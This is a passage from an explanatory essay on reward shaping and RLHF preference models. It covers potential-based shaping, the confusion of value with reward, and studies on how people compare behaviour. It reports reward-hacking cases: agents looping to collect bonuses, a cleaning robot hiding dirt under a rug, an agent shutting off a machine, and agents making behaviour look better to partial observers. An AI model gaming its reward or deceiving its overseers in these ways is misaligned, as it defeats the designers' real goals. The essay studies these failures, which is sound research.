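[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and each later intermediate term cancels in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score from that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

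The argument works for any potential, even a badly chosen one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can make an inferior policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still use such a reward safely, such as a bonus for the queen that is too small to affect how often a chess program wins.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on small grids where an agent has to find a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. One bonus, like the bicycle's reward, rewarded every move that brought the agent closer to the goal and ignored moves away from it. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. With a γ of 0.99, repeating this forever adds up to about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.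 None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test runs looped. When the bonus used the same distances in potential-based form, agents ended up reaching the goal in 97% of tests on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

### Paying for value and paying for changes in value

Under the theorem, a designer can add even the value function V to the reward, as long as the agent is rewarded for changes in value instead of value itself. The three-state example has a terminal reward of 20 and a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the common state. If the agent received the value of each state it visited as reward, it would stay in the instrumental state forever, collecting about 16.8 per step.

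Now let V be the potential, with no discounting, so that the extra reward for a step is V(s′) − V(s). An agent that stays in the instrumental state gets an extra reward of 0, so it still earns −1 per step. An agent that always moves gains 16.8 on reaching the instrumental state and 2.1 on reaching the terminal state, then loses 18.9 on returning to the common state. These cancel out, so its average reward remains 1.12. Without discounting, the leftover term in the proof doesn't shrink, but it stays within a fixed range, so its effect on the average reward becomes negligible as the number of steps grows.

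Learning also becomes much easier. Rearranging the equation for V gives

r(s) + E[V(next state)] − V(s) = ρ

for the best action in any state, where ρ is the best average reward. Every good decision therefore brings an expected 1.12 at once. Staying in the instrumental state brings −1, which is about 2.1 less, and this shortfall is exactly the advantage of that action. The agent no longer has to wait for the distant result of a choice, because the extra reward already includes it.

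Designers rarely know V, since finding it amounts to solving the task, but a rough potential can still help. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potential as its guess about the value of each state. Experience can correct a bad guess, but it can't correct a reward function that rewards the means to a goal, because the agent has no other standard to check that function against.

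The bonus for keeping the queen in chess becomes harmless in this form. Let Φ be 0.5 while the program has its queen, and 0 once the queen is gone or the game is over. Ignoring discounting, a program that loses its queen is penalized 0.5 on that move, which is useful immediate feedback, and a program that keeps its queen is penalized the same 0.5 when the game ends. The bonus therefore gives the program no reason to keep its queen unless doing so helps it win.

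### When a limited learner needs a different reward

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued in 2009 that rewarding an agent only for the designer's actual goal isn't always best. They said the designer should choose whichever reward function leads the agent to do best by the designer's standard, and that for a limited learner this function may also reward means to the goal. They used evolution as their model. An animal that learned only from how many descendants it left would get feedback far too late to use. Hunger gives animals a reason to eat today, and play may let them practise skills before they need them.

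The three-state example shows how this can happen with an agent that looks only one step ahead. From the common state, moving to the instrumental state gives a reward of −1, so the agent stays where it is and receives 0 forever. A bonus of 3 for the instrumental state raises the proxy reward there to 2, which is enough to make the agent move. The terminal reward of 20 is then one step away, so the agent continues to the terminal state, and its average true reward rises from 0 to 1.12.

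The same bonus that helps the short-sighted agent harms one that plans far ahead. With the bonus included, staying earns 2 per step, while moving on earns 22 every 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step. The far-sighted agent therefore stays, and its average true reward falls from 1.12 to −1.

The argument therefore depends on the learner's limits. An agent that can fully optimise the true reward already gets as much of it as possible, so no other reward function can help it get more. For a weaker agent, rewarding means to the goal can help if the designer tunes the reward to that agent's weakness and to the environments it will meet, and if neither changes much afterwards. There must also be some way to detect when the reward stops working. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death, bankruptcy and reproductive fitness as slow outer tests that constrain faster but possibly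 misguided learning. A taste for sugar served people well when sugar was scarce, but selection has had little time to adjust it since sugar became plentiful.

Shaping with a good potential avoids the dilemma. With V as the potential, both the one-step planner and the far-sighted agent take the right action in every state. Singh and colleagues' case is stronger when the designer cannot construct a useful potential but can try out many reward functions and measure the true result of each. Evolution works under roughly these conditions, but a developer with one expensive training run and no reliable measure of success does not.

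### Progress rewards for robots

Robotics researchers now learn potentials from video. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge how far a robot has got with a task such as folding a T-shirt or inserting a part. They trained it on data from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model's estimate of progress, Φ, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. They adjust the model for each new task using one human demonstration. The robot then receives a reward of 1 for finishing, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step.

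It might seem simpler to pay the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under discounting, however, these increases add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Without the γ, the robot is again rewarded for being in promising states. Suppose a part sits crookedly in its slot at 90% progress, and the robot has to pull it out, falling to 50%, to finish the job 30 steps later. With a γ of 0.99, the robot loses 0.4 at once, while the later gain of 0.5 is discounted to 0.37. The progress reward therefore favours leaving the part crooked. The potential-based reward adds the same total whichever the robot does, so only the reward for finishing affects its choice.

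In tests on three real tasks, robots succeeded 85.0% of the time with the full method and 41.3% without the potential-based form. Without that form, they learned to stop when the task was nearly finished. Across eight real tasks, the full method succeeded 95.2% of the time, against 68.0% for robots rewarded only at the end, but the two groups also used different learning algorithms. In simulation, the success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%. There, progress rewards mainly sped up learning, since robots needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way to their final performance.

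The reward for finishing can itself be given in error. To avoid having a person watch every attempt, Tan and colleagues count a task as complete once the model's estimate of progress reaches 0.95. The theorem guarantees that shaping won't divert the robot from reaching 0.95, but not that a task scored at 0.95 is actually done. The model correctly classified 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts. Tan and colleagues recognise that a robot may get into situations where the model's scores are wrongly high, and propose trusting an estimate less when predictions made from the start and from the goal disagree.

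Osei's cleaning robot, which learned to hide dirt under a rug, had correct shaping too. A potential guided it towards the nearest dirt and, when it was carrying dirt, towards the bin. The shaping couldn't correct the faulty reward, because shaping preserves the best policies of whatever reward it is added to.

Many designers still use bonuses that aren't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote rewards that include penalties for standing still and don't have the potential-based form. According to the paper, an agent can't accumulate a one-time milestone bonus by repeating the milestone, though the bonus may still change which route the agent takes. A bonus given at every step is more dangerous because it can make the agent put off finishing.

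### Where the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes a run that never ends. If an episode stops after n steps, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the agent finishes, and an agent can exploit that. In the chess example, if the programmer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end of the game, the program keeps the 0.5 for its surviving queen, and keeping the queen becomes a goal in itself again. Marek Grześ proposed the standard remedy in 2017, setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode.

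This remedy has a side effect when potentials are negative. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Falling into lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, falling in adds a reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward adds about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total either way, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But early in training, an agent responds to the reward it has just received. During the first 500,000 training steps, agents with a wide view died in 22.5% of episodes without shaping and in 53.3% with a potential based on straight-line distance.

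The theorem covers only the best policy, not how quickly a learner will find it or whether it will find it at all. Straight-line distance ignores obstacles, and on the lava task it gave no clear benefit over no shaping. A potential based on the shortest walkable path led through the gap and raised final success from 76% to 93% for agents with a wide view. But on the easier wall task with a narrower view, three of ten agents using that potential went in loops and never learned the task, while all ten agents without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus their potential gave for every step spent far from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

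The gains were smaller on a humanoid robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that potential-based rewards barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to changes in the size of the rewards. This helps in practice because a designer using ordinary bonuses has to find a size large enough to guide the agent but small enough not to distract it.

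Another difficulty arises when the potential changes during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives such changes, so designers can improve a potential as they go. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this proof. But the cancellation still requires the agent to lose, on leaving each state, exactly what it gained for arriving there. Many modern algorithms store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so a reward calculated with an earlier potential may no longer match the current potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers how far the guarantees hold with stored experience and rescaled rewards, and lists the effect of fast-changing rewards on a learner's stability as unresolved.

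Rewards for curiosity fall outside the original theorem because they depend on what the agent has already seen, not just on its current state. They can also distract the agent. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reaching situations it couldn't predict kept watching a screen that showed random images. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's past and devised ways to convert such bonuses into potential-based form. In two small grid environments, the converted rewards kept agents from settling on inferior policies and sometimes sped up training. The method requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions, which excludes most rewards for keeping future options open.

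## What human preferences reveal about goals

People who compare two unfinished chess games consider how each is likely to end. They may prefer a position with a queen because it makes winning more likely, and a reward model trained on their choices can assign reward to having the queen itself. Whether the learned reward includes people's expectations about the outcome depends on how they compare segments of behaviour and on how the learning method assumes they compare them.

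### Three ways to score a stretch

Researchers have proposed three main formulas. Each gives a stretch of behaviour a score, and the probability that a person prefers stretch h to stretch h′ is σ(score of h − score of h′), as before. For a stretch that starts in state s₀, takes actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ and ends in state sₙ, the scores are

- partial return: r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)
- cumulative advantage: A(s₀, a₀) + … + A(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)
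- bootstrapped return: r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

A is the advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. RLHF usually uses partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed cumulative advantage, but reverses its sign and calls it regret. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, in which V is the person's own expectation, which may be wrong.

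They illustrate the differences with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly on a grid. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot starting in the second and the treasure in the last. The treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step gives a reward of −1. In stretch A the robot moves one step left, to the first cell, and in stretch B it moves two steps right, to the fourth. The person may believe that the left edge is a dead end, or that the row wraps around, so a robot that leaves on the left reappears on the right.

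| Score | Dead end: A | Dead end: B | Wraps around: A | Wraps around: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Under partial return, the person prefers A 73% of the time whatever she believes about the edge, because A is shorter. Under the other two formulas, she prefers B 88% of the time if she thinks the edge is a dead end, and A 95% of the time if she thinks the row wraps around.

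Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return agree here because every action is deterministic. The values of the intermediate states therefore cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus V(s₀). Both stretches start in the same cell, so V(s₀) does not affect the comparison.

The two formulas give different scores when luck is involved. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and wins 100 once in a thousand draws. Buying it has an advantage of −0.9 whether or not it wins, because advantage measures a decision by its expected payoff. Bootstrapped return and partial return use the actual outcome, so a winning ticket adds 99 to the score.

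### Which formula describes people

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each step gave −1 or −2 depending on the road surface, and some cells held a coin worth 1 or a roadblock worth −1. The researchers recruited people online, explained the rewards as sums of money, let them drive the van, and then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or paid little attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

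They tested each formula on choices they had not used to fit its scale. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret predicted choices clearly better than partial return, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained. Even among pairs of drives with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the drive that did more to improve the van's prospects.

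The regret formula also needed less data than partial return. Both always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but regret did so more often with between about 20 and 90. The researchers had collected some of the pairs in the data only to improve partial return's results. Without those pairs, partial return produced policies worse than driving at random.

One problem with partial return is that choices based on it can fail to reveal important differences in reward. Suppose a gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning some amount, and the alternative is a safe 0. A person who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. Her choices therefore don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of choices based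 on regret is always enough to determine which policies are best.

Their experiment is good evidence that people look ahead, but it does not show what they do when their beliefs are wrong. The researchers had taught participants the rules and rewards of the game, so their beliefs were probably close to the truth. The result of every move was also certain, so the data cannot show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

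Most existing work still assumes partial return, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a formula between partial return and regret. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats these as the two mainstream models.

### Feedback as a message

Other evidence comes from people who reward single actions. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The trainers responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Six of the moves formed a loop back to the dog's starting point, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave this loop a positive total, averaging 1.20. A dog that maximised its rewards would repeat the loop forever and never enter the house.

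When asked, 92% of the trainers expected a dog to prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they did not think that dogs ignore later rewards. They seem to have meant their feedback to tell the dog which moves were right. Seventeen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen rewarded dogs for being on the path even when the dogs were walking away from the house, which comes closer to treating a means as an end.

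In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight days. They gradually reduced the rewards for correct moves, but on the last day 24 of them still gave the dog a positive total reward for following the loop. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance, so the trainers never saw it exploit their rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues addressed this in a longer study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by having people teach learning algorithms that responded to the feedback. People again showed a strong tendency to use rewards as messages.

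Feedback that a move was right resembles an advantage, because it depends on where the move leads. But these trainers gave correct moves a positive reward instead of 0, which created loops an agent could repeat to collect more reward, as happened with Knox and Stone's robot trainers. People in these studies rated single moves instead of comparing stretches of behavior, so the results support the regret formula only indirectly.

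Rewards learned from comparisons also seem to include expectations of later reward. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments as showing that rewards learned with the partial-return formula include anticipated reward, and they infer that people's choices probably depend on anticipated reward too. This is plausible, but there could be another explanation. A situation that usually comes just before a reward often appears in the same stretch of behavior as the reward, so a neural network may assign reward to both even if people judge only what they see.

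People may also reject the higher-scoring stretch for reasons unrelated to the future. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the stretch with the lower return, although the screen displayed both returns. The paper's explanation is that high-scoring behaviour can look clumsy or indirect.

### What people believe about the agent

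The regret formula assumes that people judge each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people also consider what they think the agent can do. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A person who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, while one who doubts the car's abilities prefers the inland one. The paper's alternative formula replaces the best policy with the policy the person thinks the agent will follow. In a human study, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

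Overestimating the agent's ability can do damage. If people prefer the cliff road because they expect perfect driving, and the trained car falls short, it may drive off the edge. Dandekar and colleagues also analyse a simpler case in which a risky action leads to a state where the agent's next choice wins or loses. Taking the risky action is a mistake if the agent would then make the losing choice more than half the time. In their simulations, it was often better for people not to assume the agent would act perfectly.

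Bootstrapped return can account for this objection without a new formula, because V can represent any expectation about the future, including that the agent will make mistakes.

### How value turns into reward

Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. Marklund and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that, under certain conditions, the learner then learns the whole value function instead of the reward.

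In the theorem, rewards depend only on states, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. One step leads from s₀ to s₁ and the other from s₀ to s₁′. The person's score for the first step is r(s₀) + V(s₁), where V(s₁) already includes the reward in s₁. She therefore prefers it with probability

σ(r(s₀) + V(s₁) − r(s₀) − V(s₁′)) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

The learner adds up the fitted rewards in both states, so it predicts a probability of

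σ(r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₀) − r̂(s₁′)) = σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′))

In both expressions, the shared starting state cancels. If r̂ equals V, the predictions match the person's choices exactly, and no other predictions fit unlimited data better. Every best-fitting r̂ must therefore give these same probabilities. Since σ never takes the same value twice, it follows that

r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

The last condition is that the comparisons link all the states, directly or indirectly. If two states are never compared with each other but each is compared with a third, the difference between them can be found by adding the differences along that chain. So r̂ equals V plus the same constant in every state. If the person's expectations are correct, this is conflation of degree 1, the highest possible. If they are wrong, the learned reward also contains her mistakes.

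In the three-state example, with the same numbers as before, moving on from the instrumental state leads to a value about 2.1 higher than staying does, so a person prefers moving on about 89% of the time. Her choices are sensible, and the learned reward predicts them perfectly. But an agent trained on that reward stays in the instrumental state forever, as does any agent rewarded with value in this example.

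Marklund and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that this is no accident of the numbers. If people choose by bootstrapped return with the correct value function, and the comparisons meet the conditions of Theorem 2, then every policy that maximises the average learned reward has a true average of −1 whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

Here M is the terminal reward and ε is the chance of leaving the common state. If ε is 1/15, the learned reward fails once M exceeds about 1.08. Pursuing the terminal reward is worthwhile only if M exceeds 1, so in this case the learned reward fails almost whenever there is something to gain. By contrast, the same authors' Theorem 1, which covers slight conflation, requires M to be large and ε to be small.

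Marklund and colleagues expect the learner to recover a mixture of reward and value from longer stretches, though they don't prove this. For example, suppose people compare stretches of ten chess positions in which their side either has its queen throughout or lacks it throughout, and the final positions differ in value by 1.6. The learner can explain the choices by giving each position with the queen an extra 0.16. This extra reward is smaller than it would be with shorter stretches, but an agent can still collect it on every move while it keeps the queen.

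If people instead chose by exact cumulative advantage, a learner that assumed partial return would mistake advantage for reward, but this would not change the best policies as long as people's beliefs were correct. The damage from the usual method therefore depends on which of the two forward-looking formulas people follow, and the delivery game does not show which one that is.

### Learning goals and beliefs together

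Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the learner's formula. Their method fits a reward function and a value function together, choosing the pair whose bootstrapped returns make people's choices most probable. Both functions can be neural networks. The developers then train the agent on the reward function alone.

The method can separate the two because a state's reward counts every time a stretch passes through it, while its value counts only if the stretch ends there. Suppose the person in the treasure example wrongly believes that the row wraps around. She likes stretches that end in the first cell, but passing through it and ending elsewhere doesn't appeal to her. If the first cell were rewarding in itself, she would like both kinds of stretch.

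The choice of comparisons therefore matters too. When rewards are attached to states, comparing the single steps in Theorem 2 gives no information about r, because r(s₀) cancels. The data must include longer stretches or stretches that start in different states.

An alignment theorem supports the method. It rests on two axioms about a person's preferences, both over endless futures and over stretches.

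- Reward representation: some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones. She prefers the future with the higher average reward and, if the averages are equal, the one that gains more along the way.
- Alignment: the person has some picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond. She prefers one stretch to another exactly when she prefers the endless future that would follow from it according to that picture. In the picture, the starting point has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

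If both axioms hold, some pair of functions r and V expresses her preferences between stretches through bootstrapped returns. In any such pair, r also expresses her preferences between endless futures. This holds even if her picture of the world is inaccurate.

Such a pair exists because we can measure every reward relative to the long-run average the person expects. The total for an endless future is then the sum of these relative rewards within the stretch plus the value of the state where the stretch ends. The expected average depends on her beliefs, but it is the same in every state, and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of endless futures. In tasks that end, such as the robot's maze, subtracting a constant can change the ranking, so the result doesn't automatically carry over.

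The alignment axiom is stricter than it needs to be. A person who judges only by partial return violates it, because she in effect assigns every state a value of 0, which does not match any imagined future that contains rewards. Marklund and Van Roy deal with this by adding a fictitious state with no reward, where she can imagine every stretch ending.

### When the learner assumes the wrong formula

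Nobody knows for certain which formula people's choices follow, so it matters how each learning method performs when the choices follow a different formula from the one it assumes. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether each method would recover a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data. In analyzing people who choose by cumulative advantage, they assumed that the learner knows how the environment really works.

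| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The assumption that human preferences are based on bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row of the table. It also handles choices based on partial return, because these are the special case in which the value function V is 0 everywhere.

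If a learner assumes that people compare partial returns when they actually compare bootstrapped returns, the reward it learns depends on which pairs they see. Suppose two actions in the same state earn 0 and 0.5. In the comparison shown, the worse action leads to a state that the person values at 1, and the better one leads to a state that she values at −1. Adding each reward to the value of the next state gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so she chooses the worse action about 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the learner will rank the actions incorrectly, even if all her values are correct.

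A learner that assumes people's preferences reflect cumulative advantage can go wrong even when people judge only what they see. For example, an agent might start in a good state, where staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero, but leaving leads to a bad state, where every action gives a reward of −1. People who choose by partial return prefer leaving the good state because its immediate reward is higher. The learner infers that leaving is better in the long run, so the agent moves to the bad state.

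No method succeeds when people choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. Cumulative advantage has no separate term for what the person saw happen, so the learner cannot separate her goals from her beliefs. In the treasure example, the learner would conclude that stepping left from the first cell is a good decision, although it leads nowhere. This gap is serious because the regret formula has the most support from human data.

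### The test on a 5-by-5 grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people with the same goal but different beliefs. Both want a robot on a 5-by-5 grid to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward is 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One believes the robot cannot pass through walls. The other believes the grid wraps around, so this person values every corner highly because the goal seems very close from there.

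Each person compared pairs of short random walks, choosing according to the bootstrapped-return formula. To make the test harder, the researchers removed walks that ended in the same cell. The method recovered the shared reward for both people. Reducing the typical error (root mean squared error) to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons.

That is about 600 comparisons for each of the 25 cells. The delivery game yielded 36 usable preferences per person, so collecting this many at the same rate would take more than 400 people. A neural network could generalize between similar states, so the number of comparisons need not grow in proportion to the number of states, but this experiment used a separate number for each cell. The simulated people also followed exactly the formula that the learner assumed. The test therefore shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs,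 but not whether it would do so with real people.

Learning slowed considerably when the researchers multiplied the first person's values by 2, 4 or 8. This is probably because large differences in value make most choices nearly certain, so the choices provide little information about small differences in reward. This is a problem because values differ most when a lot depends on the distant future, which is also when confusing value with reward matters most.

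### Stretches that end in the same state

A careful choice of comparisons can reduce this problem. If two stretches h and h′ both end in state s, the difference between their bootstrapped returns is

[partial return of h + V(s)] − [partial return of h′ + V(s)]

When two stretches of behavior end in the same state, the value of that state, V(s), cancels out of the comparison whatever the person believes it to be, leaving only the rewards inside the stretches. Even a learner that assumed people compare partial return, the sum of those rewards, would therefore interpret such choices correctly. On the 5-by-5 grid, learning was faster when all the stretches ended in the same cell, and the benefit grew with the scale of the values.

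In chess, people might compare two sequences of moves that reach the same position. A player who cares only about winning would have no reason to prefer either, even if her side kept its queen longer in one, so the learned reward function would not reward keeping it. Comparing finished games or other whole trajectories, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, works similarly, because nothing can happen after either ends. But comparing whole trajectories can make it harder to tell which step led to the preference, and in a complicated environment two partial sequences will rarely end in exactly the same state.

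Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge other limits of their formula. It treats a person's beliefs as fixed, although watching the robot fail to pass through a wall might change them. It assumes that her goals depend on things the learner can observe. It doesn't cover people who see only part of what the agent does, and this partial view can encourage the agent to make its behaviour look better than it is.

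### Changing how people choose

Developers could also keep the formula and ask people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with three interventions in a delivery game. They showed people the partial return or regret of each stretch of play, trained them to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment had a control group that received no intervention.

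In games with random outcomes, they also tried to steer people towards the change in expected return, which is the bootstrapped return minus the starting state's value, computed with correct values.

| Intervention | Intended formula | People (intervention, control) | Did choices move significantly towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
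| Showing the score | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | No | Yes |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
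| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Mixed |

The researchers judged the last column from graphs of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving, and they did not run a statistical test. Most of the groups were also very small.

Showing people the score had a strong effect, but it requires knowing the true reward, in which case there is no need to learn it. Training people is more practical, but its effect did not carry over to a new game when they had learned to calculate regret, perhaps because the calculation tired them. They reported more difficulty concentrating than people trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the partial-return group's choices fitted partial return.

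Rewording the question takes by far the least effort of the options. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the ordinary game. In the game with random outcomes, a question meant to move people towards the change in expected return significantly moved them towards regret instead.

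If people could judge a stretch of behavior only by what happens in it, the usual RLHF formula would be correct and their expectations would not affect the learned reward. But they would then have no basis for preferring one unfinished chess game to another in most cases, because every reward in those games is 0. Learners would need to see many stretches that include a win or a loss. Training people to judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within a stretch, also does not fix the formula's own weaknesses, which the researchers blame for the poor rewards learned after such training.

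Training people to use regret has a different drawback. It can teach them to calculate how much reward a bad decision loses, but the accuracy of the calculation depends on how well they know where each decision leads. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught their participants the rules and rewards of the game. A developer can't do this when seeking help with a task that people don't understand well.

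One suggestion is to collect people's judgements of both outcomes and decisions. A person may prefer winning a lottery to losing it, yet still judge that buying the ticket was a mistake. The two kinds of judgement together reveal more about the person's goals than either does alone, provided the learner knows whether the person was judging an outcome or a decision.

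## When confusing means with ends does harm

Two groups of researchers seem to disagree about how much damage a learner does when it mistakes people's forward-looking judgements for rewards. Knox and colleagues (2023) conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average over many training runs, and suggest this explains why RLHF works so well despite using a formula that describes people badly. Marklund and colleagues prove that the mistake can produce the worst possible policy.

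The learner in the 2023 study mistakes advantage for reward, while the learner in Marklund and colleagues' proof mistakes value for reward. An agent that receives a state's value on every step gains by staying in a high-value state, but an agent that receives advantages gains nothing by staying in any state.

### Why exact advantage is safe

Using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies because the best action in every state scores 0 and any worse action scores less. An agent can therefore collect at most 0, and only by always choosing a best action.

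Advantage also shows a learner immediately whether a move was a mistake. Knox and colleagues estimated advantages for 100 random grid worlds, using 100,000 error-free comparisons from a simulated judge. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from these estimates than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages.

Training an agent this way is roundabout, however, because anyone who has the advantage function can pick the highest-scoring action in each state. Knox and colleagues consider this the proper way to use the function.

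### Loops and endings

A learned advantage function is only approximate, and comparisons of equally long stretches of behavior cannot rule out a constant error. Adding the same number to every action's score changes both totals equally, so people's choices don't reveal that number. The best actions might all score 0.3 or −0.3 instead of 0.

As with the robot in the maze, such a constant can change the best policy only if the task ends. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it. Stepping back has an advantage of 0, so the loop totals −2. If every score is too high by more than 1, the total becomes positive, and a robot that gives later rewards full weight will repeat the loop forever.

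Scores that are too low have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent should keep a machine running, and switching it off has an advantage of −50. If the learned reward gives good operation −0.1 per step instead of 0, running the machine for more than 500 steps adds up to less than −50, so the agent gets a higher total by switching the machine off at once.

Knox and colleagues tested this reasoning in 90 grid worlds with 3 to 10 cells. The best policy finished the task in 60 of them and went on forever in the other 30. A simulated judge who followed the regret formula supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of stretches of behavior one or two steps long, with or without random mistakes. In each of the 1,080 resulting runs, the researchers compared an agent that treated the learned scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action.

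The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. When the best loop had a positive total, treating scores as rewards hurt if the agent should have finished and helped if it should have continued. When the total was negative, these effects were reversed. In the two exceptions, both agents were nearly optimal. The small number of differences is somewhat reassuring, but two agents can perform equally because both do badly, and such small worlds allow few of the more complicated errors. Knox and colleagues also did not establish what makes the best loop's total positive or negative.

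Designers can partly fix the problem by extending any stretch that reaches the end of the task early with steps in which nothing happens and the reward is 0. These steps give the learner a fixed point against which to set the other scores. In tests on 30 random grids, the extra steps moved the best actions' scores closer to 0, especially with more comparisons, but not all the way. Agents that treated the scores as rewards performed poorly without the extra steps, but adding them brought performance closer to that of agents that took the highest-scoring action.

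A more thorough remedy is to subtract the best score in each state from all the scores there, so that the best action gets exactly 0. This removed every difference in the 90 tiny worlds. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because people may not judge by regret. If people judge by partial return, the learned scores are real rewards, and the subtraction leaves an agent that takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward.

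They also suggest this problem may partly explain why researchers often run every task for a fixed number of steps. They warn that their results don't justify complacency about the usual formula, since even with the extra steps, the learned reward often pushes an agent towards or away from finishing for no good reason.

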